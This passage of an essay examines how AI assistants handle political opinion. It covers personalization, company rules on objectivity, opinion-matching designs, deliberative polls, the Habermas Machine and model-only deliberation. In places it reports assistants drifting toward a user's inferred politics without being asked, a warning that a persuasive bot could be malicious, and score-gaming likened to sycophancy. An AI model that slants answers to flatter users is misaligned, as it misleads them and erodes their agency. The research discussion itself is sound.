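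ChatGPT did not save opinion statements to memory when the researchers repeated them up to ten times. It saved them only after the researchers discussed the topics with it. Its answers then fitted each persona's supposed politics, using "economy" and "local" more for the Republican persona and "democracy" and "global" more for the Democratic one. Memory and settings had similar effects.

The researchers also compared the wording of answers using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. The answers given to the user with no stated opinions most closely matched those given to the Democratic persona entered through the settings page. If that pattern is general, a conservative gets an answer further from ChatGPT's default than a liberal does, though neither asked for a tailored answer. Two stereotyped personas and eight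 questions can't establish how common this is, and OpenAI says it removed GPT-4o, the model studied, from ChatGPT in February 2026. But a user wouldn't think to check whether a remark about abortion had changed an answer about something else.

### Tailoring the manner and fixing the facts

Personalization can also be useful. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, ran an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a true or false political statement on a subject such as immigration or inflation. Some then saw three other participants' responses. Others saw two responses and a message from a bot that had tailored its sources and rhetorical style to the reader. The bot had the correct answer and always argued for it.

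People who saw the bot's message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for the others. They could also choose whom to follow in the next round. Of those offered the bot, 70.2% followed it at least once. They also followed people with more accurate beliefs, who averaged 1.55 on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully inaccurate), compared with 2.02 in the group without a bot.

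The experiment had no bot that gave accurate information without tailoring it, so it doesn't show that the tailoring helped. It does show that a bot can tailor information and stay accurate when its designers fix the conclusion in advance. A citizen who distrusts the newspapers her neighbour reads could benefit from hearing the same fact from a source she trusts.

The method is much harder to apply to whether assisted dying should be legal, because that question has no agreed correct answer. Designers could hold the facts about safeguards constant and tailor the sources that report them, but someone would still have to decide which opposing values to include. Participants also gravitated towards people who agreed with the bot, so a bot that was wrong, or merely partisan, might have drawn them just as efficiently towards people who shared its errors. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious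 version could do this.

### What the companies allow

OpenAI's rules bear directly on the difference between steering and drift. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes defaults that a user can override only explicitly from weaker *guidelines*, which context or a user's history can override. For instance, asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. In ChatGPT, personalization may not override anything stronger than a guideline.

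The objectivity rule's place in this order therefore matters a great deal. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults that need an explicit override. Together, these rules would let ChatGPT use its memory of the citizen's parish to choose an example she would recognize, but not to give her a Catholic answer to a question about the law unless she asked for one.

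OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models must increasingly go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's picture of what a person wants, and a new default on supporting human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

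Using more context could help or harm the citizen. If the assistant remembers that she is preparing a talk for her parish, it can sensibly start from Catholic teaching. But it goes wrong if it also infers from this that she would like a Catholic slant on whether safeguards work. The commitment to human agency counts against the slant, since she can't choose an outlook that she doesn't know she is getting.

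Anthropic's main document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the character, values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses on political questions. The company earlier described its aim as "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) reports as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement.

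Both companies make balance the default. OpenAI also ranks who may override which rule, so an outsider can point to a particular memory and argue that it should not have changed a particular answer. A description of character leaves more to the model's judgement than a ranking does, though OpenAI's latest revision also moves in that direction. Testers can check steered answers for equal depth by asking for the best case for legalization and the best case for a ban, and comparing how thoroughly the assistant argues each.

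OpenAI also limits what people may do with steering. The October 2025 edition rules out using its models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz's list includes a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. A citizen may therefore ask for the Catholic case against assisted dying, but a campaign may not use the assistant to exploit each Catholic voter's private fears. According to OpenAI's release notes, the same edition added a section discouraging language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Neither users nor outside developers can switch that section off. Though written with companionship in mind, it also serves the test of return.

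GPT-6 Luna's 0.68-point gap between liberal and conservative users is hard to reconcile with a rule that only an explicit request can change the point of view. The test doesn't prove that the model broke the rule, because the researchers used a developer interface, where OpenAI recommends its limit on personalization but doesn't require it. The test's five-point scale also forces a model to take a stance it might otherwise withhold. In ChatGPT, an assistant that had used what it remembers about the citizen could let her steer by telling her, "I started from Catholic teaching because you mentioned your parish. Shall I answer without it?"

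## The case for matching public opinion

An opinion-matching assistant would ignore the citizen's parish and everything else it remembered about her. If she asked whether assisted dying should be legal, it would draw its answer from the same 60/30/10 split it used for every user. It couldn't flatter her, because its answer wouldn't depend on what she thinks.

Matching public opinion also takes some decisions away from the developer. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable if the assistant presents a range of them, or which outlooks to allow if users can steer it. With matching, the public's answers determine which views the assistant may express and how often. If 10% of citizens hold a view, the assistant expresses it in a tenth of conversations, whether or not the developer considers it reasonable.

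These weights matter because a popular assistant could change public opinion. Suppose 1,000 citizens each ask once, and one in ten of those who hear a view other than their own adopts it. If the assistant always says "yes", it wins over 40 of the 400 citizens who don't already support full legalization, and support rises from 60% to 64%. An opinion-matching assistant gives a different answer to 240 of the 600 supporters, and 24 of them stop supporting full legalization. It says "yes" to 240 of the other 400, and 24 of them become supporters. The gains and losses cancel, as they do for the other two views. As long as every answer is equally persuasive, the assistant doesn't change the overall balance of opinion, which is about as far as an assistant that gives opinions can stay out of politics.

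Outsiders can also check whether a model has drifted from the public by comparing its answers with surveys. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) cites work by Santurkar and colleagues that used such surveys and found that the political opinions of fine-tuned models leaned left.

A developer that matches public opinion still has choices to make. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant like ChatGPT should match, and point out that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how people would answer. Poll results can also depend on how the question is worded. "Should dying patients have the right to choose?" and "Should doctors be allowed to end patients' lives?" would probably get different levels of support, and a developer could pick whichever result it preferred.

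### Scoring the match

Much of this research uses surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test that put 1,498 Pew questions to nine models. Researchers may also weight the human answers so that the sample resembles the population, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does for public opinion in Asia.

Jo reprints a Pew question about what priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. The table compares the real answers with those of two invented models.

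| Answer | Public | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 3.9% | 33.9% |

The simplest score is the *total variation distance*, the half-sum of differences already used to check steering:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

For both models this is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, meaning that 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the public's. But Model A's answers would have to move only one option, while Model B's would have to move from one end of the scale to the other. The *Wasserstein distance* accounts for this by multiplying the share of answers that would have to move by the number of steps, which gives 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 for Model A and 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 for Model B. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports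 both measures.

The Wasserstein distance works only if the answers have an agreed order. A tester might put strict limits halfway between a ban and full legalization, but a liberal who thinks pleading before a panel of doctors is degrading would reject that order.

An assistant can also score well while leaving out a view. In the invented country, an assistant that always says "yes" is 0.40 away from the public. One that says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time is only 0.10 away, although it never mentions strict limits. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example and recommend checking separately for rare but credible answers. They also warn that survey shares are estimates. If 10% of a random sample of 1,000 people favour strict limits, the margin of error is about two percentage points. In a subgroup of 50, it is about eight points, so a model may seem to misrepresent the subgroup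 only because of sampling error.

### What one citizen sees

Suppose an assistant's answers exactly match the distribution of public opinion in the country, and it draws each answer independently. Someone whose view is shared by a fraction p of the public will get a different answer with probability 1 − p. The chance that a user who asks five times never sees that view is (1 − p)⁵.

| View | Share | Chance that a holder gets a different answer | Chance that a user misses the view in five answers |
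|---|---|---|---|
| Full legalization | 60% | 40% | 1% |
| A ban | 30% | 70% | 17% |
| Strict limits | 10% | 90% | 59% |

To find the chance of meeting all three views in five answers, we subtract the chances of missing each one, then add back the cases in which the user misses two, because the subtraction counts those twice:

1 − (0.010 + 0.168 + 0.590) + (0.078 + 0.002 + 0.000) ≈ 0.31

Fewer than a third of users who ask five times will see the full range of views, whereas an assistant that presents the range would set it out in its first answer. A user would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the case for strict limits, and few people will ask the same question even five times. If everyone asks once, 46% of citizens will hear only their own view.

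The design also challenges the minority more than the majority, which is the wrong way round. Supporters of legalization have the votes to pass the law, and deliberative democrats want them to hear the minority's objections before they do. Yet these supporters are the least likely to get an answer they disagree with. The assistant represents the country accurately across millions of conversations, but many citizens never learn what their neighbours think.

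### Models that know the odds and ignore them

The calculation assumes that models can draw answers at random in the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested that assumption in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by asking models 200 times to choose among options with stated odds. Given odds of 50%, 30% and 20%, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer about 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of its replies.

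When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the whole distribution in one reply, it came within 0.05 of the target on every task. With real opinions, too, its direct estimates were more accurate than the answers it gave as individual people. The team described 100 people to GPT-4o, one at a time, and had it answer 100 Pew questions as each of them. The total variation distance between the combined answers and those of the American public was 0.46. When GPT-4o estimated the national shares directly, the distance was 0.22. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model's own answers, which tend to cluster on one or two options, from its estimates of public opinion, which fit surveys better.

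Training seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, and found that its average distance from the stated odds rose from 0.24 before it learned to follow instructions to 0.44 at the end. Raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is not enough to fix this. The maximum temperature is 2, but on some tasks the model favoured one answer so strongly that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17.

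Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but a developer would still need to check for the same fault. If an assistant said "yes" in 95% of conversations, a supporter who asked five times would have a 77% chance of hearing only "yes", compared with 8% under perfect matching. It would also push the public towards "yes", much like the assistant that always says "yes".

Training on survey data can bring a model closer to public opinion. Jo trained a small Llama model on the share of respondents who chose each answer in Pew surveys, and its average Wasserstein distance from the public fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Jo measured the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice options, which is easier than matching the public in written answers. As a side effect, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

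A developer could also skip the random draw and have the assistant report what share of the public holds each view. Jo imagines a Californian who wants to know how the state might vote on a ballot measure before anyone has polled it. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that models are better at reporting shares, but doing so would no longer be opinion matching.

### What the match leaves out

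Wu and Bodhwani point out that an assistant can match the public's answers perfectly without reflecting the public's reasons. It could say "yes" in exactly 60% of conversations, argue from personal autonomy every time, never mention the religious case for legalization, and still get a perfect score.

Answerability is harder to repair. Suppose the assistant tells the citizen on Monday that safeguards protect the frail and on Tuesday that they don't, though it has learned nothing in between. She can't treat either statement as a judgment it is ready to defend. The assistant could concede a good objection within one chat. But if such objections permanently changed its answers, those answers would no longer match the public's, so an assistant designed to match public opinion would have to keep making claims that users have refuted.

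The random draw might lead citizens to discuss questions with one another again. If the assistant told one citizen "no" and her neighbour "yes", they would have a reason to compare notes. But they would need to know that the answers were drawn at random, or each would take the answer as the assistant's verdict. The assistant could add, "I give this answer in 30% of conversations, because 30% of citizens hold this view." That would be honest, and most people would then ask what the other 70% think.

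How well the assistant does on the tests from public reason depends on what the public says. It mixes religious and shareable reasons in the proportions in which people use them, so it won't tell a user which ones to put in a letter to her member of parliament. It also sets no limit on the views it will recommend. If a fifth of the country would let only church members vote, the assistant will recommend that in one in five conversations about who should vote. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting harmful answers by keeping the assistant within a range of reasonable ones. This would work, but the developer would again be deciding what is reasonable, which the design was supposed to avoid.

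### Opinions before discussion

A more basic objection from deliberative democrats is that an ordinary survey records what people think before they have discussed the question. It gives the same weight to a nurse who has thought about assisted dying for years and a man who first considered it when the pollster called. Habermas, who wanted the public sphere to produce considered opinions, criticized politics led by opinion polls. A commentary in Deliberately Considered explains his criticism as a complaint about reducing public debate to statistics.

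From this point of view, an opinion-matching assistant is flawed because it leaves public opinion unchanged. If the argument for one side rests on a false belief about how safeguards work, discussion should lead some of that side's supporters to change their minds. The assistant instead keeps repeating the argument in proportion to its popularity.

A defender can reply that the assistant should match considered opinion instead. Researchers can measure this with a *deliberative poll*, in which they survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s, and organizers have used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies.

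Suppose such a poll in the invented country moved opinion to 50% for full legalization, 25% for a ban and 25% for strict limits. If an assistant matched the new shares, the chance that all five of its answers would omit the likeliest compromise would fall from 59% to 24%.

That is a real improvement, but the citizen gets one of the participants' final opinions at random, without having argued with people who disagreed, as they did. The reasons that persuaded the participants would be more useful to her than the share who ended up holding each opinion.

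### Scoring the reasons too

In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose that US government agencies prefer to buy models with high *public reasoning fidelity*. A model has this if it decides hard cases much as an informed public would, and for similar reasons.

Each field, such as policing or the courts, would have its own test. A committee of specialists and members of the public writes hypothetical cases, with the facts and the competing arguments, and keeps them sealed until the test. A panel of citizens, drawn by lot to mirror the relevant population, works through each case and gives a decision and its reasons. The models get the same materials. The committee then compares each model's decision with the panel's, along with the concerns, priorities and limits in their reasoning.

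Suppose the health ministry in the invented country wants a model to help review requests for assisted dying. A panel rejects a request from a patient with early dementia because she might later change her mind. A model that rejects it because the procedure is expensive should score lower than one that rejects it for the panel's reason, but matching survey answers would not distinguish them because both reach the panel's decision.

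Frazier and Reddie concede several problems. Their score rewards similarity to the public, so when the panel is wrong, a model that reasons better loses points. Developers might also train for the score in ways that make a model's reasoning worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target, and they compare the result to sycophancy. Sealed cases make such training harder, but they can't stop a developer from training a model to imitate public opinion in general. Government may also consider fewer ideas if agencies choose a model for resembling the public and officials adopt its reasoning.

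Technical questions are another difficulty. Few citizens have views on how much capital regional banks should hold, so a panel may follow whichever expert is most persuasive. The score would then partly measure agreement with the committee that prepared the materials.

Frazier and Reddie make their most damaging concession on divided issues such as abortion and guns, where they say averaging the public's views produces a position that almost nobody holds. On these issues they would instead ask whether a model can represent the competing lines of reasoning fairly, and they connect this to the neutrality that Executive Order 14319 requires. This amounts to switching to the range-presenting design on the questions that divide citizens most, and assisted dying would surely be one of them.

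Despite its name, the proposal also doesn't guarantee public reasons in Rawls's sense. If a panel defended the second-doctor rule by saying that life is sacred, the best-matching model would give patients the same reason.

The proposal is stronger as disclosure. Frazier and Reddie say it is meant to show officials and the public where a model's reasoning differs from the public's, and that law or expertise may justify the difference. An agency could publish the comparison without favouring the closest match. Developers would then gain less from training models to score well, and a model that reasoned better than the panel would not lose a contract for differing from it.

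### What deliberating citizens want from chatbots

Citizens can also deliberate about how an assistant should behave without settling what it should say about particular laws. In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports the opinions of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed 38 proposals over a weekend. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating.

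The table gives the percentage in favour of five proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal for chatbots | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw perspectives from the user's national organizations, whatever their human rights records | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| Draw on them unless the perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalize some groups | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
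| Use past conversations without informing the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Prioritize standardized responses that don't rely on user data | 61% | 57% | 57% | 65% |

Majorities in all four countries also said that chatbots should cite the user's local media and national organizations, even when this conflicts with the chatbot maker's values, but they attached a condition about human rights. That condition resembles the fair-boundary test, and an assistant that simply matched public opinion would not meet it.

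In their full wording, the proposals on perspectives were for chatbots to "provide the tradeoffs on a topic", and they differed in which sources a chatbot should use. Nobody asked participants to choose between an assistant that sets out the tradeoffs and one that gives a single answer, so their responses are not clear evidence that they prefer the first.

Participants cared about consent to personalization. Deliberation made them less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. In Brazil, the average rating of that proposal fell from 5.1 to 4.0, while the control group's hardly changed. Ratings also fell significantly more than in the control groups in Spain and the United States, but not in Germany. Majorities supported both standardized responses and personalization with permission, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a wish for users to turn on personalization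 themselves.

These proposals were about using personal data to improve the user's experience. They didn't cover whether a chatbot may lean towards a user's politics, so the results don't directly show what citizens think of drift. But people who object to a chatbot using their old conversations without telling them would probably object at least as much if it used those conversations to slant an answer about the law.

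## Whether an assistant can stand in for other citizens

The participants in Meta's forum discussed chatbots with one another before they gave their final opinions. Someone at home who asks an assistant about assisted dying isn't discussing it with anyone who will vote on it. On one view, no assistant, however designed, can make up for this, because citizens can reach a shared judgment only by answering one another. On another view, people already do much of their deliberating in their own heads, and an assistant could help them do it better.

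### Hearing an argument from someone who holds it

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question know little even about that side. He thought they had to hear the opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and would do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who would present the arguments together with refutations.

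Like these teachers, an assistant can make the religious case for legalization and, a minute later, make the case for a ban just as fluently. The citizen's neighbour can't do that, but he cares how she votes, so he won't let her change the subject when she has no answer. He may also have a reason that isn't in any summary of the debate.

One could reply that an argument is equally good whoever makes it. Mill partly agreed, since he thought people without real opponents should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. An assistant can play devil's advocate better than most people. But most citizens of the invented country disagree with her, so she doesn't need to imagine an opponent, and on Mill's account arguing with the assistant would be practice for meeting a real one.

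A conversation with the neighbour can also change his mind. If she shows him that two doctors could miss pressure from relatives, he may vote for tighter safeguards. Showing an assistant the same thing doesn't change any votes. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference in Habermas's terms. A chatbot adapts to what a user writes, but it doesn't reflect on its own norms and revise them, so it isn't a proper communicative agent.

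### Deferring to other people's discussion

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different problem in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose a citizens' assembly, a random sample of the country, spends several weekends discussing assisted dying and recommends strict limits. Some reformers would want everyone else to accept the recommendation because people like them have thought the question through.

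Lafont objects that the members resembled the public only when they arrived. The discussion then changed their opinions, as the organizers hoped, and a citizen who wasn't there can't tell whether it would have changed hers the same way. If she accepts the result anyway, she defers blindly to people she can't hold to account and lives under a law that nobody has justified to her. Lafont therefore argues that the rest of the public must still be persuaded.

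An assistant can invite this kind of deference by saying only that "a citizens' assembly studied this and chose strict limits," which asks the citizen to trust the members. If it also explains the arguments that persuaded them, she can judge those arguments herself. Saying "I have weighed all sides, and strict limits come out best" is worse, because no citizens took part in the weighing. Lafont does think assemblies can be useful for provoking wider debate, and an assistant could report their findings for that purpose.

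Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, such as votes in parliament, but they think models can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form publics and hold leaders to account. Their position allows a citizen to chat with a model in private, but it doesn't show that this is enough, because forming a public, unlike looking for information, requires other people.

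Farrell and Han (2025), in the Knight Institute essay *AI and Democratic Publics*, show how much work it takes to hold a public together. One example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organizers. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, its Black barbershops and part of its rural base supported the ruling. The leaders brought everyone together to restate their common goals and negotiate where each group would pursue its own. The coalition stayed together, and the next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

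An assistant could have quickly explained the Muslim members' view of abortion to a suburban Christian, but it couldn't have given her a reason to keep working with them. She had that reason because the groups had negotiated with one another for years and still needed one another. Farrell and Han concede that ISAIAH is unusual and that strong civic associations also helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. So lasting groups don't guarantee good politics, but a citizen with only an assistant has no chance of it.

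### Deliberating in one's own head

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a more solitary kind of deliberation in his 2000 essay *Democratic Deliberation Within*. Millions of people can't all talk with one another, and even in a small meeting, each listener has to work out privately what a speaker means and whether it matters. Goodin therefore wanted democracies to help people imagine themselves in others' places, for example through novels and films. People can also imagine themselves in the place of someone who never comes to meetings, such as a patient too ill to leave home.

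Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, one of the theorists of meta-consensus, later studied an Australian citizens' jury. The jurors' views changed more while they were learning about the issue than during the formal discussion. This supports Goodin's point, though the jurors knew, while thinking privately, that they would soon have to discuss the issue with one another. Someone alone with an assistant may not think as hard.

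An assistant suits Goodin's purpose better than a novel does, because the citizen can ask it questions. But Habermas's objection to Kant still applies, because she may imagine her neighbour wrongly or adopt the model's mistake about him. Goodin meant private reflection to supplement public discussion, and an assistant would serve both if it led her to ask her neighbour a better question.

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should support conversations among citizens. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members because facilitators, venues and travel cost money. Language models could translate, summarize thousands of comments and keep discussions civil at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues set four conditions: AI should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and add to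 active citizenship without replacing it.

Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish AI that discovers agreement from AI that generates it. Suppose 10,000 citizens write comments on assisted dying, and a program finds that supporters and opponents both endorse one woman's sentence, "Nobody should ask to die because care costs too much." The program has discovered agreement that already existed. If a model writes the sentence instead, the researchers think it risks doing the citizens' deliberating for them.

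Some systems already help people talk to each other. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six countries, in which an AI-assisted platform ran video discussions among groups of eight to ten. The platform managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil, but the participants supplied the arguments. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online chat an assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but their policy positions stayed the same.

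These uses meet Mill's demand that people hear opposing views from those who sincerely hold them. They also support the claim that a private chat with an assistant isn't enough, because here the assistant helps by improving a conversation between citizens.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator works between people without letting them talk to one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind and tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in five steps:

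1. Each member privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model combines the opinions into many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank these statements, and a program uses the predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves.
4. Each member privately criticizes the winning statement.
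5. The system writes revised statements in response, the members rank those, and everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Mediators call this *caucus mediation*, because the mediator meets each party separately.

To compare the system with people, the team formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for each statement their group preferred, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, which people tended to like, but members still endorsed its statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

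The researchers also measured whether the groups became less divided. Their agreement index subtracts the share of members on one side from the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Minorities had more influence on the statements than on participants' opinions. The team used a language model to place each text on a scale between the two sides. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had the same weight in the first statements. Their weight rose to 36% after the criticisms. But the majority side gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority side gained them in 20% to 26%.

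A representative sample of 200 people from the UK used the system in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change. This virtual assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a false belief that the group shares.

### Endorsing a statement

Habermas rejected the use of his name. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he argued in the Süddeutsche Zeitung that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organize deliberation around the goal of consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine gives humans a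 secondary role. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn that such tools can take the politics out of public decisions and bypass the organizations between citizens and government.

The most precise criticism, from Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), is that the results fit two explanations. The members may have thought about one another's reasons and found common ground, or the model may have produced wording that nobody minded. For instance, the citizen and her neighbour might both endorse "A caring society protects the frail and respects the dying" without either understanding how the other gets from that statement to a vote.

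Tessler and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. In another experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. Bland wording also can't easily explain why people's own positions moved. But the 372 people couldn't reply to one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. The team also found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests the procedure may matter more than the AI.

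Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of the discussions and had not changed in 60%. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the rounds of criticism pushed people beyond their first reactions, but calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants can't interact directly. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that this design gives people little chance to build trust and empathy. They also warn that in very large groups, a system that seeks endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

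A mediator can help only if people agree to use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### Measuring whether people reasoned together

Flechtner suggests that the Deliberative Reason Index could help decide between the two explanations. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues developed it to measure meta-consensus. Before and after a discussion, participants rate their agreement with a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40, and rank a few policy options. The index then compares every pair of participants, on the premise that two people's rankings of the options should be as similar as their ratings of the considerations.

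The measure of similarity is Spearman's correlation, ρ. It is 1 when two people put things in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders. With no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between the two people's ranks for an item. Flechtner writes the index in a form that amounts to

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs)

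where ρ_C is a pair's correlation on the considerations and ρ_P is their correlation on the policy options.

Take one voter from each group in the three-way electorate where every option lost to another. The opponent's order is ban, strict limits, broad right; the moderate's is strict limits, broad right, ban; and the liberal's is at first broad right, ban, strict limits. Suppose they rank four considerations like this:

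| Consideration | Opponent | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients would feel pressured | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Doctors should never end a life | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody should have to die in pain | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The dying should decide for themselves | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The moderate's and liberal's rankings of the considerations differ by 1, 0, 1 and 2 places, so their correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/60 = 0.4. They see the question fairly similarly, but their rankings of the three options have a correlation of −0.5. Suppose that discussion again leads the liberal to move strict limits up to second place, but nobody changes their mind about the considerations.

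| Pair | Considerations | Options before | Gap before | Options after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent and moderate | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opponent and liberal | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Moderate and liberal | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Average gap** | | | **0.57** | | **0.27** |

The index rises from 1 − 2 × 0.57 = −0.13 to 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.47. It rises even though the opponent and the liberal now rank the options in exactly opposite orders, because their disagreement about the law now matches their disagreement about what matters. An endorsement score can't measure this kind of progress.

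However, the index only covers the considerations on its list. The liberal's objection to pleading before a panel of doctors isn't one of them, so dropping it counts as better reasoning. If the list had included the objection, her first ranking might have looked consistent from the start.

Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula allows scores as low as −3, because two correlations can differ by as much as 2. Two people who agreed on every consideration but ranked the options in opposite orders would score −3. A different scale would multiply every change in score by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect the comparison between models and people, as long as both were scored with the same formula.

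### Discussions among models

Flechtner also replaced the citizens with language models. Five copies of a model, or five different models, discussed a question for two rounds, and each completed the survey of considerations and options before and after the discussion. The questions came from 12 real citizens' assemblies, so Flechtner could compare the models with 407 people who had answered the same surveys.

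The study covered 11 set-ups, which used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 that newer versions have since replaced. Flechtner ran each set-up five times on each of 12 topics under three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In one condition, the models took the survey twice with no discussion in between. In another, they were told only to deliberate. In the third, they were also told to give reasons, consider other views and avoid premature agreement.

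The models' contributions averaged 2.94 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement that runs from 0 to 4, close to the 2.98 average for participants in Europolis, a European deliberative poll.

The models' reasoning improved much less than people's. With the fuller instructions, discussion raised the index by about 0.029 for models and 0.099 for people. These estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of −0.004 to 0.076 for models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The models gained most, about 0.24, on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. They got worse on healthcare reform in Switzerland and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner warns that results for single topics are only suggestive, but if the pattern holds, models do worst on the moral questions that citizens most need to deliberate about.

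The models also had little to disagree about. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between participants' survey answers. In human groups, this distance began at 18.8 and fell by 1.2 during discussion. In model groups, it began at about 6.5 and rose slightly. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5. In the transcripts, the models were polite and thorough, but they mostly elaborated different parts of a position they already shared.

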